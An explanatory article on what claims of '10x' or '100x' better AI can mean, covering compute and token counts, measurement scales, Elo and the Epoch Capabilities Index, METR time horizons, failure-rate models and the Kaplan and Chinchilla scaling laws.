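# What "10x better AI" means, and how much training data a 10x or 100x gain would need

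## What a tenfold claim can refer to

"10x better AI" loosely means a tenfold improvement in artificial intelligence, nearly always in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Executives, investors and researchers use it, along with "100x" and "1000x", for changes in quantities as different as the computing power that goes into a model, the price of using it, its test scores and the amount of work it does. Anyone can check a tenfold change in the quantities that have a natural unit, but not in intelligence, which has no agreed unit. These tenfold improvements also require very different amounts of training text.

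### Claims on record

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made several such claims in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay. One is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. As an example, he says the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. (A token is a small piece of text, the unit in which companies bill for their models.) At tenfold a year, the price would have fallen only 15- to 30-fold over that period.

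Altman describes intelligence differently, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly computing power and data. With a base-10 logarithm, a model with 1,000 times some baseline of resources has an intelligence of 3, and each further tenfold increase in resources adds 1. Raising intelligence tenfold, from 3 to 30, would take 10³⁰ times the baseline, which is absurd, and the essay doesn't specify a baseline. Altman still expects large effects because he claims that the economic and social value of each added step grows faster than exponentially, but he offers no measurement of that growth.

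A claimed multiple can refer to computation. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, forecast "another 1000x increase in effective compute" by the end of 2028. He also wrote that the computation behind the largest models had grown a trillion-fold since 2010, from 10¹⁴ to over 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The version in MIT Technology Review, *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026), gives the same growth and the same numbers of operations but calls them "training data". Data grew far more slowly. According to the trends in Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), AI training sets have doubled every nine to ten months since 2010, which is a 250,000-fold to million-fold increase over fifteen years. Training sets for language models tripled every year, which is about a 14-million-fold increase over the same length of time.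 Describing the growth in computation as growth in training data therefore overstates the growth in data by a factor of at least 70,000.

Other claims don't refer to a measurable quantity. Masayoshi Son, who runs the investment group SoftBank, said in October 2023 that artificial general intelligence would be ten times more intelligent than all of humanity combined (Reuters, *SoftBank CEO Son says artificial general intelligence will come within 10 years*, 2023). A year later Junichi Miyakawa, the head of the group's telecoms company, spoke of an artificial superintelligence with 10,000 times the intelligence of humankind, in a talk summarised by SoftBank (2024). No unit exists for adding up humanity's intelligence and multiplying the total. Miyakawa expected that known methods would soon fail to measure intelligence if AI kept advancing at the same pace.

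### How a language model is trained

Developers train a language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses text that a program has split into tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word by Our World in Data's rule of thumb, and closer to four fifths by other counts. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this step across the whole training set, which for recent models contains trillions of tokens. A model's size is its number of parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion.

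The loss is a model's average error in this guessing game. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over text the model has not seen before. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of 2.0. At 82%, the loss would be 0.2, a tenth as much. Lower is better, but no model can bring the loss to zero, because writers have real choices about what to write next. Researchers call the part of the loss above the unavoidable minimum the reducible loss.

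Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, and its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication). In a standard "dense" model, where every parameter takes part in processing every token, the count is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

with C for compute, N for parameters and D for training tokens, repeats included. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens thus needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With numbers this large, people in the field count in orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. "100x" is two of them.

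The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass certain tests. A grader scores the attempts, and the training program changes the parameters so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that xAI's Grok 4 was first trained to predict the next token in mathematics, code and other data, then trained by reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning. The second stage requires tasks and computing power, but comparatively little new text.

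A tenfold claim can apply to one of these stages and not the other. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that xAI had increased the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold with Grok 4, whereas *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts* says that training as a whole took more than ten times the processing power of the previous version. If reinforcement learning had made up a tenth of the earlier total, increasing it tenfold would raise total compute to only 1.9 times the earlier amount (0.9 for the unchanged pretraining plus 1.0 for reinforcement learning).

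### Inputs, efficiency and results

The quantities behind such claims fall into three groups.

A developer's inputs are parameters, training tokens and compute. These are countable, so a tenfold increase has a clear meaning if the speaker gives a baseline. For Grok 3, an earlier xAI model, the baseline varied. xAI's announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), claimed "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models". Musk had claimed ten times the pretraining compute of Grok 2, xAI's previous model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. At the launch, xAI researchers put the figure at 10 to 15 times that of Grok 2, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

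xAI also published test scores for Grok 3 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, it got 79.9%, against 79.1% for Google's Gemini 2.0. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it got 75.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65.0%. On SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, Grok 3 came in slightly below Gemini 2.0, at 43.6% against 44.3%. This is weak evidence about what compute buys, since the rival companies used other methods and xAI did not say how much compute each of their models took. But the scores could not have gone up tenfold whatever xAI had done. There is no room above 79% for that.

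Speeches about progress also cite the compute used to run finished models. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said in March 2026 that demand for computing had risen a million-fold in two years. NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) shows that he multiplied a roughly 10,000-fold increase in the computation the work requires by a "probably" 100-fold increase in usage. He called the result a feeling that everyone in the industry shares. Even if the figure is right, it measures demand for NVIDIA's product rather than the ability of any model.

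Efficiency is how much result a developer gets from each unit of input. The usual measure is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* quotes researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, who define effective compute as the increase in scale that would have been necessary to match a model's performance without any innovation. If a new method needs a third of the compute to get the same result, a developer who adopts it and triples the physical compute has nine times the effective compute.

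Suleyman uses "effective compute" differently, to mean the number of calculations a computer can actually run during a training job, as opposed to the theoretical maximum of its chips. His forecast of 1000x by the end of 2028 is in line with past trends if better algorithms count towards it, but a steep acceleration if they don't. Our World in Data reports that training compute doubles about every six months, which would bring a factor of about 45 over the 33 months from his article to the end of 2028. Suleyman also cites research that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months, which would multiply that by about 17, for a total of just under 800.

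A tenfold claim about results can refer to loss, benchmark scores, the length of task a model can handle, price, speed or work done. A single announcement can contain several factors of different sizes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* claims that the model produced its answers on GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, at more than 11 times the speed and less than 1% of the cost of human experts. Expert judges rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons and preferred the professional's in the other 29.1%, so someone has to check the model's work to find the weaker answers. If a task takes a professional eleven hours and the model one, but checking takes two, the gain in speed falls from 11 times to under 4. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* argues that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries,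 oversight and errors.

Once models reach the level of top professionals, translating a factor in one group into factors in another is mostly guesswork. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has published a guess, which it labels speculative, that each tenfold increase in effective compute might give three times as many copies of a model running in parallel, 1.25 times the speed, and a twentyfold improvement in rank among human professionals, for instance from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th best. The article also proposes measuring the gain in quality as about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability per tenfold step, and its author prefers this measure overall. By this measure, each step adds a fixed amount to the quality of the work, much as in Altman's formula, but still multiplies the number of copies and the speed.

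### GPT-4 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. How many times better is GPT-5?

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, about 61 times as long. A March 2026 correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the factor may be nearer 50.

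The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI fits from results on over 42 benchmarks, according to its *Grok-3 mini*. GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150, a rise of about 24 points. This doesn't make GPT-5 "19% better", because the index's zero point is arbitrary and ratios between scores are meaningless. The size of the rise is also uncertain, since Epoch's interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7. The same two models are some 50 to 60 times apart on METR's measure, which sounds more impressive, but the two results don't conflict because the scales measure different things.

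Of the two models, only GPT-4 has usable figures for training compute and data, and these are estimates. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* equates 10²⁹ FLOP with 5,000 times GPT-4's training compute, which puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A high-end graphics card from 2020 would need about 18,000 years to do that much computation, based on Our World in Data's figure for such a card's yearly output. Our World in Data puts GPT-4's training data at almost 13 trillion tokens, over 2,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia. OpenAI has published neither GPT-5's training compute nor its number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot say with any confidence how many times more compute or data went into the 61-fold gain in task length, or how much of the gain came from better methods.

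### Ten times what, and at what cost in data?

A complete tenfold claim names both the quantity being compared and the baseline, which may be last year's model, a competitor's or a human professional. Even a clear claim about compute does not settle how much data the gain would need. If the developer of the earlier model, with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, had ten times the compute, the formula above would allow several choices. The developer could keep the model's size and train on 20 trillion tokens, or grow it to a trillion parameters and train on the same 2 trillion tokens. Raising both by the same factor gives about 316 billion parameters and 6.3 trillion tokens. The developer could also train the original model on the old text ten times over, or put the whole increase into reinforcement learning. All of these options use ten times the compute, but they need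 anywhere from zero to 18 trillion tokens of new text, and the resulting models would not be equally good.

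## Measurement theory: which scores can be multiplied

"Ten times as many" has a clear meaning for training tokens because the count starts at no tokens. A score of zero on a test or capability index often doesn't mean a complete lack of ability, so the ratio between two scores depends on where the scale's designers put zero. Measurement theory, the study of what numbers can represent, classifies scales by which comparisons still hold after a change of units.

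### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. In a race, the runner in second place may finish a hundredth of a second behind the winner and a minute ahead of the runner in third. Numbering the places 1, 20 and 500 instead of 1, 2 and 3 would lose no information.

An interval scale also has equal steps. Going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same amount of warming as going from 20 °C to 30 °C, and the steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 and from 68 to 86. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the ratio of the same two temperatures is 1.36.

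A ratio scale has a true zero, a point at which there is none of the quantity. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. The two temperatures are 283 and 293 on that scale, so the warmer one is 3.5% hotter. Length, duration, money and counts also have ratio scales.

"Ten times" is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Suppose one thing scores a and another scores 10a. An interval scale allows anyone to multiply every score by a positive number m and then add a constant c, which turns the two scores into ma + c and 10ma + c. Ten times the new first score is 10ma + 10c, which equals the new second score only if c is zero, meaning that the zero point stays fixed.

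Altman's formula, in which intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources, fails this test. If he had chosen a baseline ten times smaller, every model's intelligence would go up by 1. Two models at 3 and 30 would move to 4 and 31, and the ratio between them would fall from 10 to 7.75, although neither model had changed.

### From 90% to 99% correct

A true zero doesn't settle which multiple to quote. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and its successor answers 990.

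- Accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, which is 1.1 times as many right answers.
- Errors fall from 100 to 10, a tenfold reduction.
- The odds of a right answer go from 9 to 1 up to 99 to 1, which is 11 times as high.

Each of these ratios is legitimate, and which one is useful depends on the application. A customer who pays for right answers gets 10% more of them. A company that employs someone to correct each wrong answer pays for a tenth as many corrections.

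At the other end of the range, a model that improves from 1% to 10% gives ten times as many right answers but reduces its errors only by a factor of 1.1 (from 990 to 900 per 1,000 questions). The odds again rise 11-fold. Because odds rise by the same factor at both ends, they are a convenient base for scales that cover both weak and strong models, such as the Elo and ECI formulas below.

Guessing also complicates ratios, because a model that knows nothing still scores about 20% on a test with five options per question. An improvement from 22% to 40% is 1.8-fold in raw accuracy but tenfold in points above chance (2 to 20), so someone who wants to report a large multiple can choose a measure that gives one.

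### Elo ratings and winning odds

Chess federations rank players by Elo ratings, and websites that ask users to pick the better of two chatbot answers rank language models in much the same way. Behind these ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength s:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The odds that A beats B are s_A to s_B. A player of strength 10 beats a player of strength 1 in ten games out of eleven. Strength has a true zero (a player who always loses), so "ten times as strong" means exactly ten times the odds of winning against any given opponent.

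An Elo rating R is a logarithm of strength:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A tenfold increase in a player's odds of winning, with a draw counted as half a win, is always 400 Elo points, whatever the starting rating. The effect of doubling a rating depends on where the player starts. Going from 100 to 200 multiplies the odds by 1.8, while going from 1,400 to 2,800 multiplies them by about 3,200.

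The ratio of strengths also depends on the contest. A player who wins two games out of three against an opponent has odds of 2 to 1. In a best-of-five match, the same player wins 79% of the time, at odds of 3.8 to 1, without having become any better. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the example of two job applicants, one 10% more productive than the other. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will hire the more productive applicant nearly every time, so that applicant's odds are enormous. To an employer who only notices differences of 50%, the two look almost equal.

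If users prefer one chatbot's answers to another's at odds of 10 to 1, the better chatbot may be only slightly better in a way that users reliably notice. The tenfold figure accurately describes users' preferences but doesn't measure how much more work the chatbot can do.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same mathematics works when the opponent is a test. A model that scores 50% has even odds against the questions, and a model that scores 33% has odds of 1 to 2, so the first has twice the strength at answering those questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a framework of this kind to compare models that took different tests. They needed one because most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months of their release. Their framework is the basis of the ECI, and its formula is

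score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is a model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty, although in the formula for training compute they stand for compute and tokens. The slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below. Lewis uses this relationship to work out capability gaps from scores, so if one model scores 88% and another scores 27% on the same benchmark, they are 3 units apart. Epoch AI does the same for all its models and benchmarks at once, finding the values of C, D and α that best reproduce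 the known scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if a third model was tested on both.

The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, because only the difference C − D matters. Halving all capabilities and difficulties while doubling all slopes also changes nothing. Epoch AI therefore has to pick two reference points, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. On this scale, GPT-5 looks 15% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50, GPT-5 would look 67% better with the same test results.

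Even if "10x" has no meaning on this index, "10 points more" might, but that depends on the logistic (S-shaped) curve. On this curve, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% each count as one unit. On a straight line, the first rise would count over three times as much as the second (23 percentage points against 7). Nothing about the models themselves requires Epoch AI to use the logistic curve. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and that the two versions explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. These results are too close to justify choosing one version over the other.

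The choice matters less for the overall picture than for any single step. Lewis finds that replacing the ECI values with the models' ranks, which discards the size of the steps, gives a similar-looking chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. There is no obvious reason why tests of chess puzzles, science questions and programming should do so. Without this assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

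Counting in odds doesn't solve this problem either. Rearranging the formula gives ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D), so a one-unit gain in capability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^α. That multiple depends on the benchmark's slope, α. It is 2.7 for a slope of 1 and 7.4 for a slope of 2. By Lewis's count, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which could make steady progress look as if it were accelerating.

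Using the original framework, Ho and colleagues estimated that capability may have risen about twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, yet many users had been less impressed by GPT-5. They suggested that the many models released in between had made GPT-5 less of a surprise, or that sparse data had made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis attributes the sizes of these steps to the modelling assumptions.

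### Time horizons

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's current suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from a second to over 20 hours. For most of them METR pays skilled professionals to do the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the others it relies on estimates. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to its successes and failures:

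P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the model succeeds half the time. With natural logarithms and a β of 0.6, it would succeed on 80% of tasks a tenth as long as h and on 20% of tasks ten times as long. The horizon for any success rate p follows from the same curve:

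horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

This is nearly the ECI formula, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But METR measures t in minutes by timing people instead of inferring it from the models' scores. Minutes have a true zero, so a tenfold horizon means a model reaches the same success rate on tasks that take people ten times as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so completing more tasks of the same length doesn't lengthen the horizon.

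Some errors also leave multiples unchanged. According to one of the measure's main developers, writing for METR (2026), taking the arithmetic mean of the human times would raise them by about 25%. If all of them rose by the same percentage, every horizon would grow by 25% and the ratio between any two models would stay the same.

The choice of tasks does affect the ratios. GPT-5's horizon is 61 times GPT-4's on METR's revised suite. For the original suite, Epoch AI lists horizons of 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, a ratio of 26. The models are the same, so the difference between the two ratios comes from which tasks METR included and how it ran them.

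Individual horizon estimates are even less certain. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reports just under 12 hours, but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. When METR counted all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the record was strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, and a few failures on very easy tasks flatten its slope, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

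### Lewis's case against every scale of capability

Lewis, writing as a contractor for the research group Forethought, argues that no existing measure gives the size of an improvement in AI capability. Such a measure would need a score proportional to the thing being tested, and that thing would have to be practically identical to what people care about. Speed meets both conditions in sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. It fails the second condition as a measure of footballing ability. Running speed has a ratio scale, but the best footballer in the world does not run ten times as fast as an average professional, and a player who ran twice as fast wouldn't be twice as good.

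According to Lewis, most AI measures fail in the same way. Benchmark scores put models in roughly the right order, but they don't show how many times better one model is than another. A maths student who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better than one who gets four, but nobody would call that student 50% better at mathematics. Lewis makes the same objection to loss, which he compares to human reaction time. He considers money the least bad measure because people care about it directly.

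The time horizon is the hardest case for Lewis's argument, since it has real units and a true zero. He considers Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released within three months of each other. Their 50% horizons are 293 and 719 minutes on the revised suite. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (426 minutes) would be larger than the gain from no capability at all to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes). That would make a routine upgrade a bigger advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds absurd.

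Moving the zero or changing the unit wouldn't help, because neither affects which of two steps is larger. Using the 80% horizon shrinks the step to about 40% of all earlier progress, which is still a lot for three months. This happens with exponential growth in general, because whenever a quantity more than doubles, the increase is larger than its previous total.

Lewis suggests that the exponential may arise because the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of a task, as when a beginner needs weeks for a problem that takes a specialist an hour. METR's own engineers completed maintenance tasks on METR's code about ten times faster than outside contractors, so the length of a "two-hour task" depends on who does it. If difficulty is the logarithm of human time, then capability should be the logarithm of the horizon. On that scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 1.3 doublings,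 about a fifth of the 6.4 doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. This sounds far more reasonable, but it makes "ten times as capable" meaningless again, because the zero of a logarithmic scale depends on the unit. It falls at a horizon of one minute if time is measured in minutes, and at one hour if it is measured in hours.

### Replies to Lewis

Epoch AI defends comparing differences between ECI scores, but not ratios. It says the ECI scale is linear, and "in theory" a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. GPT-5 scores 24 points higher than GPT-4, and its time horizon on METR's original suite is 26 times as long, or 4.7 doublings, which fits this rule well.

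This agreement shows that the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon rank and space these models alike, but not that either is proportional to capability. Lewis accepts the agreement and considers the two charts the same picture with a different vertical axis. The formulas are almost identical, so the similar results are weaker independent confirmation than they appear.

METR's reply is closer to a concession. In its January post, METR says that the time horizon is imprecise and differs by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. The horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. METR also warns that "doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation", because a model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways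 that each take a person longer to resolve. METR does stand by the long-run trend. An error that doubled every horizon would leave the trend's doubling time unchanged.

A bolder answer is to accept Lewis's absurd conclusion. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and a system that can do two-day jobs is useful in ways that a system limited to one-hour jobs isn't, even if the two differ only slightly in some underlying ability. Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), calls human time a "common currency" for very different tasks and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. If task length is what matters, Opus 4.6 did add more of it than all earlier models together. Lewis grants that time could be the true currency of capability, but objects that anyone who holds this view must also say that a mathematics student is many thousands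 of times as capable as a five-year-old, and that a model could be 100 times better than an average expert at something and still fall far short of the best human work.

Some empirical evidence also counts against it. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known pay, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Higher-priced jobs should take more hours of work, and METR says it still doesn't know why price fails to predict success there.

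One commenter on Lewis's essay questions his standard, arguing that even temperature has no single correct scale for every purpose. A chemist could say that 300 K is "twice" 290 K, since many reactions run about twice as fast after a ten-degree rise. Engineers get by with measurements that predict some outcome they need. This objection seems right, and it limits what Lewis's argument rules out. Saying that a horizon grew tenfold is meaningful and useful as a claim about a set of tasks. It misleads only when someone reads it as a tenfold increase in intelligence, or in the amount of a job that a model can take over.

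### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a mechanism that would connect two of these measures, error rates and task lengths. He supposes that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need, and that one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success then declines exponentially with length, like the chance that a radioactive atom has not yet decayed:

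P(success) = e^(−λt)

with λ as the failure rate. The 50% horizon is the half-life, ln 2 / λ. If λ falls by a factor of ten, the half-life grows by a factor of ten, and so does the horizon at every other success rate.

The earlier example of 90% and 99% shows why. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it has a 50% chance of completing a chain of about 6.6 steps. At 99%, that chain grows to about 69 steps, 10.5 times as long. Cutting errors tenfold raises accuracy on single questions by only 10%, but it lets the model do work about ten times as long. By the same rule, a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row.

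Under Ord's formula, every model's horizon at 80% success should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times its horizon at 50%. METR's first paper reported horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50% for its best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. Across the models in the paper, the ratio was roughly 0.2.

Claude Opus 4.5 missed the prediction by much more. Its 50% horizon on the original suite was 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. Part of this gap may come from METR's method, because a fitting mistake made all the curves too shallow until March 2026. But Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar gap after the correction, with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 719. The ratio between the two is still sensitive to a few easy tasks. Erasing the failures on tasks under 15 minutes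 would raise it from about 0.1 to over 0.2, which is still less than a third.

Gus Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption with the whole curve instead of two points on it. He refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

P(success) = e^(−(λt)^κ)

A shape parameter κ of 1 gives Ord's constant rate. The failure rate rises over time if κ is above 1, as in a part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. People who get through the first part of a task rarely fail later, perhaps because they are better at correcting their mistakes. Larger models had lower failure rates overall, but Hamilton saw no link between model size and κ.

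Ord accepted the result, and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that models probably don't have a constant failure rate. With a κ of 0.6, which he cites as typical, the 80% horizon should be 15% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is closer to the measured 27 minutes than the 93 minutes predicted by a constant failure rate. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like κ, which would have explained the rest of the gap, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was similar to the estimates for other models.

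The tenfold rule does not hold for a Weibull curve. With a κ of 0.6, a tenfold cut in the failure rate at every minute lengthens the horizons by a factor of 10^(1/0.6), or about 46, because failures are rarer later in the task and each extra minute adds less risk. Ord's original essay is therefore wrong to claim that cutting the failure rate by some factor at all times lengthens every horizon by the same factor, whatever the shape of the curve.

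Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling failure rate overall even if the rate is constant within each task, because the hard tasks tend to fail early and leave the easy ones. If that explains the fall, a tenfold cut in the failure rate on every task still lengthens every horizon exactly tenfold. METR's data offer some support, since they show that tasks of similar length clearly differ in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The results so far can't separate this explanation from a failure rate that truly falls during a task, so under these assumptions a tenfold cut in failures could multiply the task length by anything from 10 to 46.

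Horizons at high reliability are even harder to estimate. For a model with a 289-minute horizon, the constant-rate model gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, and the Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 gives 15 seconds. Hamilton compared Weibull curves with METR's logistic ones and found that each fit better for seven models, although Ord reports that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, more than its entire suite contains.

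### Where "10x" has a meaning

| Measure | Does "10x" have a meaning? | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, training tokens, compute | Yes | Ten times the input, with no fixed effect on results |
| Loss | Yes, for the reducible part | A tenth of the avoidable prediction error |
| Accuracy | Yes, from a starting score of 10% or less | Ten times as many right answers |
| Error rate | Yes | A tenth as many wrong answers |
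| Odds of a right answer | Yes | For example, a rise from 50% to 91% correct |
| Bradley–Terry strength | Yes | Ten times the odds of beating a given opponent |
| Elo rating | No | A difference of 400 points is tenfold winning odds |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No | Only differences are comparable, and their size depends on the chosen curve |
| Time horizon | Yes, for a stated success rate and set of tasks | The same success rate on tasks that take people ten times as long |
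| Failure rate per minute of human time | Yes | A tenth of the failures per minute, and tasks at least ten times as long under Ord's and Hamilton's models |
| General capability or intelligence | No | Nothing, without an agreed unit and zero |

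## Training experiments with fresh text: what ten times the compute buys

A developer with ten times the compute can train a larger model, use more text, or both. To find the best mix, researchers have trained hundreds of small models and fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict loss from parameters, training tokens and compute. According to fits published since 2022, the best use of ten times the compute includes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as much text and should lower reducible loss by about a third. Cutting reducible loss to a tenth would take 200 to 3,200 times as much text. The range is wide because small differences between the fits become very large when extrapolated that far.

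### Kaplan's power laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

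Loss followed a power law in each input as long as the other inputs weren't limiting the model, which means that every tenfold increase in an input multiplied loss by a fixed factor. That factor was 0.84 for parameters, 0.80 for training tokens and 0.89 for compute. Compute has the weakest effect because a developer has to divide it between parameters and tokens.

The formula C ≈ 6ND also appears in this paper. To process one token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to change the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

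Kaplan and colleagues then looked for the best way to use a given amount of compute, C. They found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. By these results, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

### The Chinchilla experiments

Over the next two years, developers used most of their extra compute to train larger models. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was three times the size of GPT-3, but both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that such models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate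 the best split of compute between model size and training data.

They first trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and found which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and used each one to train models of different sizes. For each budget, plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve, with the best size at the bottom. Models that are too small can't represent enough patterns, and models that are too large use up the budget before they have trained on enough text. Finally, they fitted a single formula for loss to all the runs.

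The three methods gave similar answers, with the best number of tokens growing as C^0.50, C^0.51 and C^0.54. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about three times as large and is trained on 3.2 to 3.5 times as much text. The result hardly changed when Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget method on a different web collection (C^0.50) and on computer code (C^0.47).

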